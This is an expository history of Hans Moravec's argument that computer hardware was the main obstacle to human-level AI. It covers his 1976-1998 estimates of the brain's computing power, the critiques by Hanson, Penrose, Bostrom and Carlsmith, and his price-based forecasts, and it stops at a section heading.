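# The hardware route to human-level machines and the early objection that software was the obstacle

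## What the hardware argument claimed

Artificial intelligence began as a field of research in the 1950s, when a few laboratories set out to write programs that could reason, play games and handle language. Twenty years later, no program came near human performance in most areas. The hardware argument is one explanation of that failure. Its proponents claimed that the computers of the 1970s were about a million times too slow to do what a human brain does, and that the steady fall in the price of electronics would remove the obstacle by a calculable date. Opponents thought that speed mattered little or not at all, and that the field lacked ideas, programs or knowledge.

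Hans Moravec made the case most fully. He was a doctoral student at Stanford University in the 1970s, working on robot vision, and he kept revising his estimates for decades. His adviser John McCarthy, who had named the field, disagreed. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and that a handful of theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Edward Feigenbaum, also at Stanford, led the development of expert systems, programs that apply human specialists' rules to solve problems in a narrow field. He and Douglas Lenat, who later directed a long effort to write common sense into a computer by hand, argued that a program's competence comes mainly from the specific knowledge it holds.

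### AI in the late 1970s

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, updated in 1978, surveyed the field's achievements without belittling them. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could occasionally beat champions. Chess programs played at a good amateur level. In March 1977 one from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against players in the rating classes just below master, running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those that earlier chess programs had used. Ten years of work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had produced a program for algebra, trigonometry and calculus (called Mathlab in this essay and Macsyma in Moravec (1977), *Intelligent Machines*) that in many ways outdid most people with experience in those subjects.

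Below that level, programs had achieved little. Some could understand typed English with a restricted grammar and vocabulary. Others could interpret spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words. A visual inspection program might decide whether there was a screw at the end of a shaft. The results were most disappointing in seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning, which people do with no feeling of effort.

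Moravec argued that evolution has wired the human nervous system specially for seeing and hearing, and that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for these functions. He thought algebra was different because people are so bad at it. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) later put the human ability to do general calculation at less than one instruction per second, so even a slow computer easily outperforms a person. This fits the survey well, but so does the rival explanation that algebra and chess have few rules and a closed subject matter, whereas a program needs a great many facts about the world to understand a street scene or a conversation. The survey alone cannot show whether the obstacle was too little speed or too little knowledge.

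Moravec was writing a program to drive a vehicle with a television camera across cluttered ground, judging the distance of obstacles from how they shifted between pictures. The program needed several minutes of computing for each picture, too slow to drive a vehicle at any useful speed. The slowness also limited his experiments. He could often tell whether a change had helped only after tens of pictures, which took hours. He could not reasonably try many promising ideas because they would have slowed the computation by another factor of 10 or 100. One of these ideas, taking pictures more often than every two feet, required very little new programming. When Moravec argued that faster computers would lead to better programs, he relied mostly on these lost experiments.

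### The PDP-10 and the vocabulary of the debate

He ran that program on a PDP-10, the standard machine of AI laboratories in the 1970s and Moravec's basis for comparison. Digital Equipment Corporation designed it for time sharing, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once, each as if alone. Bell, Kotok and colleagues recount in *The Evolution of the DECsystem 10* (1978) that McCarthy was among the outside users who advised on the design of its predecessor. The original model, the KA10, cost about half a million dollars new. In the configuration Moravec assumed, it had a little over a megabyte of memory. A large installation of a later model took up about ten full-size cabinets and weighed over six tons, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The Digital Equipment Corporation PDP-10*. The largest scientific machines of the day ran about 100 times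 faster than the PDP-10 and sold for around 10 million dollars.

Speed in this debate is usually measured in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers. Moravec credited the KA10 with roughly 1 MIPS. Bell and colleagues, who worked for the manufacturer, gave its average as 0.38 MIPS, and that of the KL10 model of 1975 as 1.8. The two figures for the KA10 differ by a factor of less than three, which hardly matters next to an alleged shortfall of a factor of a million. The computing power available to each researcher matters more. Moravec estimated that time sharing reduced it by a factor of ten, that a convenient programming language reduced it by another ten, and that running the program through an interpreter, which translates it step by step, could reduce it by ten more. Together, these reductions might leave a user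 with a thousandth of the computer's power.

"Raw power" is Moravec's phrase for the amount of computing a machine can do per second, whatever program it is running. "Human equivalence" is the point at which a computer can do as much processing per second as a human brain is estimated to do. A machine could reach that point and still have no useful program to run. Moravec sometimes used the term to mean human-level performance itself, as when he wrote that a million small computers "should permit human equivalence", and a careless reader can confuse the two senses.

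The remaining terms concern how a program can get by with less power. Much of early AI worked by search, which means generating possibilities and checking them. A chess program, for example, tries its own moves, the replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. Brute force means relying on the machine's speed to try very many possibilities, with little to narrow them down. An algorithm is the method of calculation, and a better one reaches the same answer in fewer steps. Knowledge, in this debate, means facts and rules about the subject. For example, a program with a stored library of chess openings doesn't have to work out its first moves.

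Hardware, algorithms and knowledge can partly substitute for one another, so it is hard to say how much raw power a task needs. Moravec based one of his comparisons between the PDP-10 and the human eye on an image-processing program hand-tuned in machine code. If he had assumed the same program in interpreted Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, he would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers. If he had assumed that engineers could take the computers apart and rewire the components for this single task, one computer might have been enough. Greater efficiency takes more design time, since a good Lisp program requires far less labour than special circuitry. Any estimate of the gap between computer and brain therefore depends on the standard of programming assumed.

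### The premises

Moravec spread the argument over several essays and never set it out as a list. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. The human brain does a definite amount of computing per second, and one can estimate it.
2. The computers that AI researchers use fall short of that amount by a known factor.
3. The price of computing falls at a steady rate.
4. Sensors and motors improve too, so a robot's body will not hold it back.
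5. Once the power is there, the programs will follow.

These premises imply that machines with human abilities will appear at about the time computers as powerful as a brain become affordable.

Moravec supported some premises much better than others. He calculated the size of the gap in two ways, from the visual system and from a count of neurons, and both results were near a million. For the fall in prices, he used a chart of transistor costs since 1950 and concluded that the gap could close in about ten years. These arguments only give a date for human equivalence. To get from there to a thinking robot, he needed the premises about bodies and programs, which he introduced as assumptions in his 1976 essay. In a single sentence on sensors and effectors (the motors, arms and hands through which a robot acts), he claimed that existing technology already surpassed human performance in many areas,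 but he gave no measurement or trend. On programs he wrote "Suppose further that software development keeps pace", and added in brackets that this should become easier because big computers are great programming aids.

Moravec (1976) gave further support for the premise about programs in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. Octopuses and squid, he noted, evolved their large brains and imaging eyes independently of the vertebrates; their last common ancestor was something like a hydra, with a primitive net of nerves. He described a filmed octopus that failed several times to reach a lobster in a sealed bowl, retreated to its lair, then returned and pulled the cork. He reasoned that if evolution produced intelligent behaviour more than once, building it may not be as hard as people suppose. This is a fair argument that it can be built, but a poor guide to how long that will take, because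 evolution had a billion years of nervous systems to work with and an octopus that can pull a cork is still far from human intelligence. Moravec's answer was that human culture develops new capabilities many orders of magnitude faster than genes do.

Under the heading "Harangue" he then compared AI with the history of flight. Flying with a weak engine is very difficult, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers refined wings most effectively once they had bad aeroplanes to learn from. He thought AI was still at the weak-engine stage. He claimed that brute-force solutions to most of its problems were known, though he named none, and that no available computer could run them. As a result, he argued, researchers spent their effort looking for methods that needed less computing power, which might not exist. With more power they could run competing schemes side by side, see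 which worked, and use the results to improve them. Better programming tools would speed up the next round. The early programs would be clumsy, but he thought this approach would lead to efficient ones sooner than theory would.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who agree that hardware matters may still be claiming quite different things, and evidence that sinks one claim can leave another afloat.

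The weakest claim is that hardware is necessary, meaning that no program, however clever, will match people across the board on a machine with a millionth of the brain's power. A single such program on a PDP-10 would refute it. The raw-power essay starts from this position. Moravec wrote there that "an essential ingredient is absent" from many current conceptions of the road to AI, and the title and the sentences that follow make it plain that he meant computing power. It was one ingredient among several, and he named some of the others towards the end, in a passage he called "Bombast". He thought the problems of AI were engineering problems of scale and complexity, which would yield to "incremental improvements and occasional insights into sub-problems". He mocked colleagues who wanted to find the laws of intelligence first, and asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had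 gone looking for the universal laws of rocket construction. He also qualified the claim of necessity. He granted that physics presumably allows something functionally equivalent to a human being but vastly smaller and more efficient, in which case the brain's power is the amount that evolution ended up with and need not be the minimum.

In 1998 Moravec made the bolder claim that hardware determines how fast AI progresses. He wrote that AI machines tend to improve at the same rate as researchers get access to faster computers. His main evidence was the field's stagnation between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful in that period, but tight budgets kept the power available to AI programs at around 1 MIPS, which he thought explained the stagnation. Refuting the claim would require showing large and regular gains on unchanged machines, or fast machines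 that brought no gains.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not dismiss most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? He also suspected that Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were a biased sample. They were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited them, and had chosen fields they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs contained. There was no particular reason to expect progress in those other fields to follow the speed of machines.

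Moravec replied with a small model. It assumed that 1,000 researchers each have a computer of 100 MIPS, that full human performance requires 100 million MIPS, and that the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers would then reach the goal in year 20. If half of the researchers were dismissed and the savings spent on hardware, the date would be year 19. If only ten remained, each with a supercomputer, the date would be year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could make the necessary discoveries in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that the model did not specify how many trials the work would take, or how that number varied with the number of researchers. If adding people caused no loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people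 on the day the hardware became cheap. Moravec had by then qualified his position. He said that computer power was the pacing factor "under current circumstances" and that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, so hardware sets the pace only while enough people are working on everything else.

Moravec never made the strongest form of the claim, that hardware is sufficient and a computer with the power of a brain would bring intelligence with it, leaving the programs as a detail. In the exchange with Hanson he said that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed, and that AI would take a "feasible (but non-zero!)" amount of trial and error. In 2004 he described the growing computer as a platform on which to evolve the algorithms, so the algorithms would still have to be evolved. But his timetable in the 1976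 essay set aside no time for writing the programs. It had the hardware arriving in ten years and machines that think as well as people beginning to appear in the same ten years. Someone who looked only at those dates could fairly conclude that he thought hardware was enough.

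## Estimating the computing power of a brain

The hardware argument depends on the ratio between a computer's speed and a brain's. The computer's speed is easy to measure, but to estimate the brain's, Moravec had to decide what counts as computing in a piece of nerve tissue. He changed his method more than once between 1976 and 1998, and his estimate rose about a hundredfold.

### Counting operations in vision

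Moravec's raw-power essay of 1976 begins with the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a picture of a million points. Neurons in and near the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, perform simple operations on this picture, such as detecting edges or motion. He assumed that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets images, does the same kind of work in successive layers, each producing a more abstract version of the one before. The cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs a single operation, so he estimated that it performs a thousand operations per picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, which makes 10,000 operations per second, each covering a million points.

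For the computer, he chose one typical operation, subtracting the average brightness of the surroundings from each point. A tightly hand-coded program on a PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to do this for a picture of 256 by 256 points, so a million points would take at least 160 seconds. Performing 10,000 operations of that size every second would require 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s.

Moravec then cut this figure to 100,000, because a program can save effort by applying an operation only to the parts of a picture that need it. He allowed a factor of ten for this saving, which he did not measure, and rounded down.

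The figure of a thousand layers is the weakest step in Moravec's estimate. He inferred it from the thickness of the cortex and did not identify the operations. It also fits badly with his assumption, later in the same essay, that a neuron changes state about once per millisecond. At that rate a picture would take about a second to pass through a thousand layers in turn, and people recognise what they see much sooner, so many of the operations would have to run in parallel. The total could still be right, but the thickness of the cortex would then be a poor guide to it.

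### Counting states

Moravec's other derivation of 1976 ignores what the brain is doing and asks how many different states it can reach. His idea was that things which compute a great deal change in complicated and unexpected ways. A stationary rock is completely predictable, so it does little computing. He borrowed a measure from information theory. Suppose a system can move from its present state to any of N next states, and that state i follows with probability pᵢ after an expected time tᵢ. The system's compute power, in bits per second, is

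CP = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) / tᵢ

where the sum runs over all N states. If every next state is equally likely and takes the same time t, this shrinks to CP = log₂N / t. Doubling a machine's speed doubles its compute power, and two independent machines have the sum of their separate powers.

In one microsecond, a PDP-10 can execute one of 32 instructions, using one of 16 accumulators (fast working registers) and one of 262,144 memory locations. That gives 2²⁷ combinations, or 27 bits per microsecond, which is 27 million bits per second. Moravec considered this too high because many sequences of instructions lead to the same result. To correct for this, he assumed that the order of the million instructions in a second never matters, and divided the number of reachable states by the number of possible orderings. This removed 18.5 million bits and left 8.5 million bits per second.

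Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing and able to change once per millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. He called this "about a million times the maximum power" of the PDP-10, but dividing it by the corrected PDP-10 figure of 8.5 million gives 4.7 million. The uncorrected figure of 27 million gives 1.5 million, which is closer to his claim, so perhaps "maximum" referred to that figure. The neuron count is also uncertain. Earlier in the same essay, Moravec put the count for animals of near-human intelligence at a hundred billion, which would raise the ratio to about 12 million.

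An error of a factor of five or ten in the estimate does little to weaken the claim that computers were far too slow. It does change the predicted dates, because by Moravec's reckoning the price of computing normally took five years to fall tenfold.

The more serious problem is that Moravec measured the brain and the computer by different standards. He counted the brain's components and assumed every neuron could switch freely, but for the PDP-10 he counted instructions, which use its components in a few fixed patterns. Moravec recognized this and also calculated the computer's power from its components. If the processor consists of 100,000 devices that can each switch in a ten-millionth of a second, and engineers could rewire them for each task, its compute power would be a trillion bits per second. The brain would then be ahead by a factor of only 40. The remaining factor of more than 100,000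 comes from the computer's general-purpose design. Moravec included this factor in his famous million-fold gap, so most of that gap did not come from neurons outnumbering transistors.

He made a similar point from physics. By his figures, the brain ran on 40 watts and the PDP-10 on 10 kilowatts. Measured against the least energy that physics allows for each bit, the brain was about a hundred-millionth as efficient as it could be, and the PDP-10 was ten billion times less efficient than the brain. But some of the newest electronic switches were already as efficient as neurons. A million of them, with a trillion bits of slower storage, might match a human nervous system on the same electrical power if anyone knew how to connect them. Nobody did, and he did not expect anyone to for some years.

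Compute power, as the formula defines it, is highest for a machine whose next state is completely random. It is therefore an upper limit on how much a device could be computing, and a noisy device may compute far less. In a chart in the 1978 version of his other essay, Moravec placed the PDP-10 between a slug and a bee, and a sperm whale above a human.

The first derivation concerns sight alone and the second the whole nervous system, so they don't confirm each other as directly as they seem to. They agree better when treated as estimates of different things. A shortfall by a factor of 100,000 for vision and 4.7 million for the brain would make vision about a fiftieth of the whole. Moravec thought that seeing images takes about a billion neurons, which is a fortieth of his total of 40 billion. But this agreement depends on a factor of ten that he guessed.

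### From the retina to the whole brain

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec gave up the thousand layers. He compared computer vision with the retina alone, whose circuits biologists understand better than those of any other large part of the human nervous system, and then scaled up to the brain. He restated the results in *The Universal Robot* as a billion computations per second for the retina and ten trillion for the brain. The retina figure was about the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time.

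Moravec set out the steps in his 1998 paper. The retina has about 100 million neurons and sends its output through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in light over space or time in one patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in comparable video. At 100 instructions each, a million detections ten times a second require a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

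The computation needed for an operation had hardly changed since 1976. Ten seconds on a PDP-10, which Moravec rated at 1 MIPS, is about 150 instructions for each point in the 256-by-256 picture. His estimates for the whole brain grew because he changed the number by which he multiplied the computation for an operation.

In 1988 Moravec multiplied the retina's billion calculations per second by 10,000 to estimate the computing power of the brain. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. If he had scaled by the number of neurons, 100 billion in the brain against 100 million in the retina, the multiplier would have been only 1,000 and the total one trillion. The 1988 multiplier is midway between these two on a logarithmic scale. The volume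 ratio is itself approximate. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A retina of the maximum size would have a thirty-thousandth of the brain's volume, so his ratio requires one about a third of that size.

Scaling by volume implies that the average neuron in the brain performs 1,000 instructions per second and a neuron in the retina only 10. One could defend this by arguing that connections take up space and that a neuron with more connections probably does more work. But this assumption makes the estimate for the whole brain 100 times higher than scaling by the number of neurons would.

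Moravec offered two checks on the total. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were about evenly matched. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and Moravec derived it from the estimate he was trying to support. By his own figures, a person doing arithmetic manages less than one instruction per second, an efficiency below one part in 100 trillion. Because efficiency varies so widely between tasks, the chess result does little to confirm his estimate.

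Moravec's other check used memory, assuming one byte of storage for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That makes 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate, which is the usual proportion in computers. He admitted that the proportion varies with the job. Video processors have much less memory for their speed, and automatic data libraries have much more.

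### Neurons as switches

The calculation with 40 billion neurons treats each one as a switch that is on or off. This follows the traditional picture of a neuron, which sends an all-or-nothing electrical pulse, or spike, when its inputs push it past a threshold. The calculation leaves out synapses, so a neuron counts as one bit per millisecond whether it has ten connections or ten thousand.

Counting synapses gives a much higher total. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He gave the result as 10¹⁷ operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's 100 trillion (10¹⁴). Bostrom regarded it as close to an upper limit. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to be detectable above the noise, so many of the signals are redundant. A hundred signals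 per second is also a high average. Other estimates of this type use about ten, which would reduce Bostrom's total to 10¹⁶.

Some neurons, such as the rods and cones that detect light in the retina, do not work like switches, because they release chemical signals in graded amounts instead of firing spikes. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) examined this and many other complications in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second.

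Dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its inputs, complicate the estimate. Simple models add up all the inputs and compare the sum with a threshold, but real dendrites can process their inputs before passing them on. Carlsmith worked through a small example to see how much computation this might add. A model neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and then decides whether to fire needs about 1,010 operations, if the decision takes 10. If ten branches each handle 100 of the inputs and make a decision of their own, the total rises only to 1,120. But if the model must recompute every branch each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, having 100 or 1,000 branches could increase the number of operations by a similar factor.

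There is evidence for much higher estimates. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial neural network of seven layers, with 128 channels in each, to accurately reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. Carlsmith estimated that this and similar network models require between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. For 100 billion neurons, that would mean 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. But it is uncertain how much of the modeled detail the brain uses when it performs a task. Several of Carlsmith's experts expected a few extra compartments per neuron to be enough.

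He found less reason to worry about the rest of the brain's chemistry. Neurons also release signalling molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue, but these tend to act slowly and on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons and seem to take some part in processing information. If modelling each one took as much computing power as modelling a neuron, the total would only double.

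### The retina as a sample

The retina method avoids these questions by estimating how much computing it takes to do a neuron's job, however the neuron does it. Instead, it assumes that the retina is typical of the brain. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books in February 1990, called the argument more careful than most. He still thought people knew too little about what the various parts of the brain do "for such extrapolations to carry much weight".

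Bostrom defended the assumption, or at least argued that any error would make Moravec's figure too high. Evolution has had a long time to refine the low-level task of finding edges, so he expected the retina to do less redundant work than the cortex. A program that matched the cortex's results would then need less computing per neuron than one that matched the retina's. This seems reasonable as far as redundancy goes, but the retina is unusual in other ways. Information flows through it almost entirely in one direction, and some of the best-known kinds of processing in dendrites do not occur there. If cortical neurons do more complicated work, Moravec's figure would be too low. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith gave estimates based on the retina less weight than those that count signals through synapses.

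Bostrom also described the method as multiplying the computing capacity of one neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. With Moravec's figures for the retina, that procedure gives 10¹², a hundred times less than the 10¹⁴ Bostrom attributed to him, because Moravec scaled up by volume instead of by number of neurons.

The result also depends on the comparison program. If a programmer found a way to detect edges in 10 instructions instead of 100, the estimate for the brain would fall tenfold. It would rise if the retina turned out to do more than the program. Some of the network models in Carlsmith's survey predict the spikes that ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, send down the optic nerve. At 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell, the bottom of his range for such models, modeling a million ganglion cells would take 10¹³ FLOP/s, 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. Carlsmith considered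 this weak evidence for a higher total. A network can use much more computation than its task requires, and the brain may not need every spike to be right.

Bostrom noticed that the lower estimates depend on a better understanding of the brain. A thousand instructions per second are too few to simulate a neuron that can produce a thousand precisely timed pulses per second. Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons at a time. Writing such a program requires knowing what those neurons accomplish together, and in 1998 nobody knew this for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Someone who knew only how single neurons behave and connect would have to simulate each one, which raises the estimate to something like 10¹⁷. Bostrom conceded that Moravec's shortcut might become available only after people had built a machine with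 human abilities. The size of the hardware gap therefore depends partly on how much of the software problem one assumes to be solved, and Moravec's figure is enough only if much of it has been.

### The range of later estimates

Carlsmith found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and saw less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He based the range mainly on estimates that assign some amount of computing to each signal through a synapse.

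Physics also limits how much computing a brain can do. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, used this minimum in 2016 to calculate that a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Moravec had used much the same physics in 1976 to show how far brains and computers were from the ideal.

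Estimates of the computing power needed to copy the brain in detail are much higher. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, by AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence for forecasts about AI, lists several from a 2008 report on brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom. A network of spiking neurons would require 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10²², and a model that includes their metabolism 10²⁵.

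| Estimate | What it counts | Result per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | Image operations, for vision alone | 10¹¹ to 1.6 × 10¹² instructions |
| Moravec, 1976 | 40 billion on/off neurons | 4 × 10¹³ bits |
| Moravec, 1988 figures | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ operations |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina × 100,000, by volume | 10¹⁴ instructions |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Signals through synapses | Up to 10¹⁷ operations |
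| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, listed by AI Impacts | Emulation at three levels of detail | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Computing sufficient for the brain's tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, with 10¹⁵ probably enough |

The estimates use different units (instructions, bits and FLOPs), and converting between them could shift a result by a factor of ten or more. But the disagreement is far too large for units to explain. Carlsmith's plausible range alone spans four orders of magnitude, a factor of ten thousand, and his ceiling of 10²¹ is eight orders of magnitude above the bottom of that range.

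Moravec's later totals fall towards the low end of the plausible range. The 1976 rule of thumb, a million PDP-10s, comes to about 10¹² instructions per second, which is below that range. If we take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at face value and count each FLOP as one instruction, the PDP-10 was too slow by a factor of a billion. That would strengthen the complaint that researchers in the 1970s were working with machines that were far too slow, but undermine the prediction that the gap would close in ten years.

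More neuroscience research has not yet narrowed the range of estimates much. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 no simulated worm still behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information. Researchers studying a brain have much less information, because they can record from only a small share of its neurons at once.

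A human-level machine would need enough memory as well as speed. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every step. Moravec, allowing one byte per synapse, had estimated 100 terabytes. Carlsmith assumed memory and communication would be adequate and left aside the computing needed to train a system before it can run.

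### What "equivalent" means

Moravec had rated the robot controllers of the late 1980s as equal to spiders. In his review, Penrose remarked that he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web. He also questioned the word "equivalence" itself, an objection that better data would not remove. He argued that a spider's nervous system does only what a spider needs, which does not include the enormous calculations for which scientists use computers. A general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does would have to be capable of vastly more in other respects, so a computer "equivalent" to a spider in Moravec's sense would be enormously superior to it.

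The definition in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) allows for this. It rates each creature by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. A computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a person, given the program, but a person could not imitate the computer. Moravec added that a general-purpose machine may use ten times the resources of one specialised for a task. Under this definition Penrose's point no longer counts against the estimates, though it is still a fair warning about the word. Calling a robot equal to a spider suggests that it can do what a spider does, when its computer only has the speed that Moravec thought a spider-imitating program would need.

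The definition creates a different difficulty because it asks for the *smallest* computer. Carlsmith explained why we cannot learn this from a brain. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only bridge you know of there is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the work of the steel, but you would not know how few a clever builder could manage with. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no clear answer until you say what you want to know. Carlsmith therefore looked for an amount of computing that is big enough, without claiming that it is the least possible.

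This matters for the weakest version of the hardware argument, that no program could match people on a machine a million times slower than a brain. Establishing that requires knowing the minimum computing power needed, which neither the retina method nor the synapse counts provide. The best reason to expect a minimum near the brain's level came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Carlsmith. He expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. If Christiano is right, the estimates are much better evidence for the hardware argument.

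### Whether thought is computation

All of these figures depend on the assumption that a fast enough computer can do what a brain does. Penrose complained that Moravec took this for granted, and distinguished three positions. The first, which he called strong AI, holds that the brain works as a computer and that consciousness arises from any sufficiently elaborate computation, whatever carries it out. The second, which he associated with the philosopher John Searle, holds that a computer could in principle simulate a brain and control a robot just as a person would, but that the simulation would not be conscious. Penrose held the third, that conscious thinking involves physical processes that no computer of the kind we understand can simulate.

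Much of the dispute between the first two positions does not affect the hardware argument. On Searle's view, machines could do everything people do but would have no experiences. Penrose accepted that, on this view, computers might overtake us even within the forty years Moravec then expected. Moravec's premise is about performance, so it depends only on what the two positions share.

*Mind Children* argues that the simulation would be conscious. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon who replaces a patient's brain with a computer program, one thin layer at a time. Before each step, the patient can press a button to try out the program in place of the living tissue, and notices no difference. At the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on the machine. Penrose answered that a patient might also fail to notice the loss of a small piece of brain. As more was lost, less of the person would remain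 to detect the change, and awareness could fade without anyone reporting it. This is a good reply about consciousness, but it does not show that the program would behave differently from the brain.

Of the three positions, only Penrose's own would defeat the premise, because it implies that no amount of speed would be enough. He pointed out that some mathematical procedures are precisely determined but not computable, so no computer can carry them out. The laws of physics might also be non-computable, and the brain might exploit them. He argued for this at length in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In the review he offered it as a scientific possibility, without naming any process in the brain that behaves this way.

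Penrose, Stuart Hameroff and others have suggested that the brain exploits quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Bostrom set that proposal aside as implausible. Carlsmith likewise assumed that sufficiently powerful ordinary computers can perform the brain's tasks, and noted that most scientists share this assumption, though some dispute it. Microtubules could also add to the brain's computing power without doing anything uncomputable. In 2006 Jack Tuszynski estimated that they would bring the brain's total to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If he was right, an ordinary computer could still match a brain, but it would need ten million times the computing power Moravec estimated in 1998.

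## Predicting dates from the falling price of computing

To turn an estimate of the brain into a date, Moravec needed to know what computing costs now, how fast the cost is falling, and how much someone would pay for a machine as powerful as a brain. Suppose such a machine costs F times too much today, and the cost of computing falls tenfold every five years. The machine becomes affordable after

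5 × log₁₀F years

The wait grows with the logarithm of the computing required, so large errors in that estimate shift the date by modest amounts. If the brain does ten times as much computing as expected, the wait is five years longer, and a thousand times as much adds 15 years. That is why Moravec could attempt a forecast with such rough figures for the brain. Errors in the rate at which the cost of computing falls matter more. If the cost falls tenfold every ten years instead of every five, the wait doubles.

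### The calculation of 1976

In his raw-power essay, Moravec collected the prices of transistors and of products made from them. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and 8 cents in 1965. By 1976 a pocket calculator sold for $5, or a twentieth of a cent per transistor. The price had fallen by a factor of 200,000 in 25 years, slightly more than tenfold every five years. Moravec took tenfold every five years as the normal rate and did not expect it to slow.

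He expected the cost of computing to fall much faster than normal over the next five years. When a product becomes cheap enough for a mass market, competition and large production runs push the price down further. He thought this had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening again with calculators and digital watches. Manufacturers were starting to put microprocessors into stoves, washing machines and televisions, a larger market than calculators or watches. He therefore predicted that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold in five years, then tenfold in the five years after that.

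His starting price came from the LSI-11, a small computer that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy enough extra memory to make a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. A million dollars would therefore buy a thousand such machines in 1976, and ten years later it would buy the equivalent of

1,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000

machines. Moravec had put the brain at about a million PDP-10s, so human equivalence would cost a million dollars in 1986. The processors would also have to exchange messages. In the 1978 version of his other essay he claimed that the network connecting them need cost no more than the processors themselves. Doubling the bill in this way would delay the date by only a year and a half.

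His own chart gave little support to the predicted hundredfold fall, because none of the products in it became a hundred times cheaper in five years. Transistor prices took eight years, from 1957 to 1965, to fall by a factor of 125, and the price of simple calculators took ten years to fall from $1,000 to $5. At the normal rate of decline, the million-dollar machine would have arrived in 1991.

The starting price was a bigger mistake. In his 1998 paper, Moravec listed what AI researchers had paid for 1 MIPS, about the speed of a PDP-10. It cost $100,000 in the early 1980s, about $10,000 in the middle of the decade, and $1,000 in 1990. The 1976 calculation put the price of a machine with nearly that power at $1,000 fourteen years before researchers paid so little. The figures are not quite comparable, since the 1976 price covered only a processor and memory bought in bulk, while the later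 prices were for complete computers. But the other parts, such as a case, screen and disk drive, are unlikely to explain the hundredfold difference between the 1976 price and the early 1980s price.

### Two kinds of forecast in 1978

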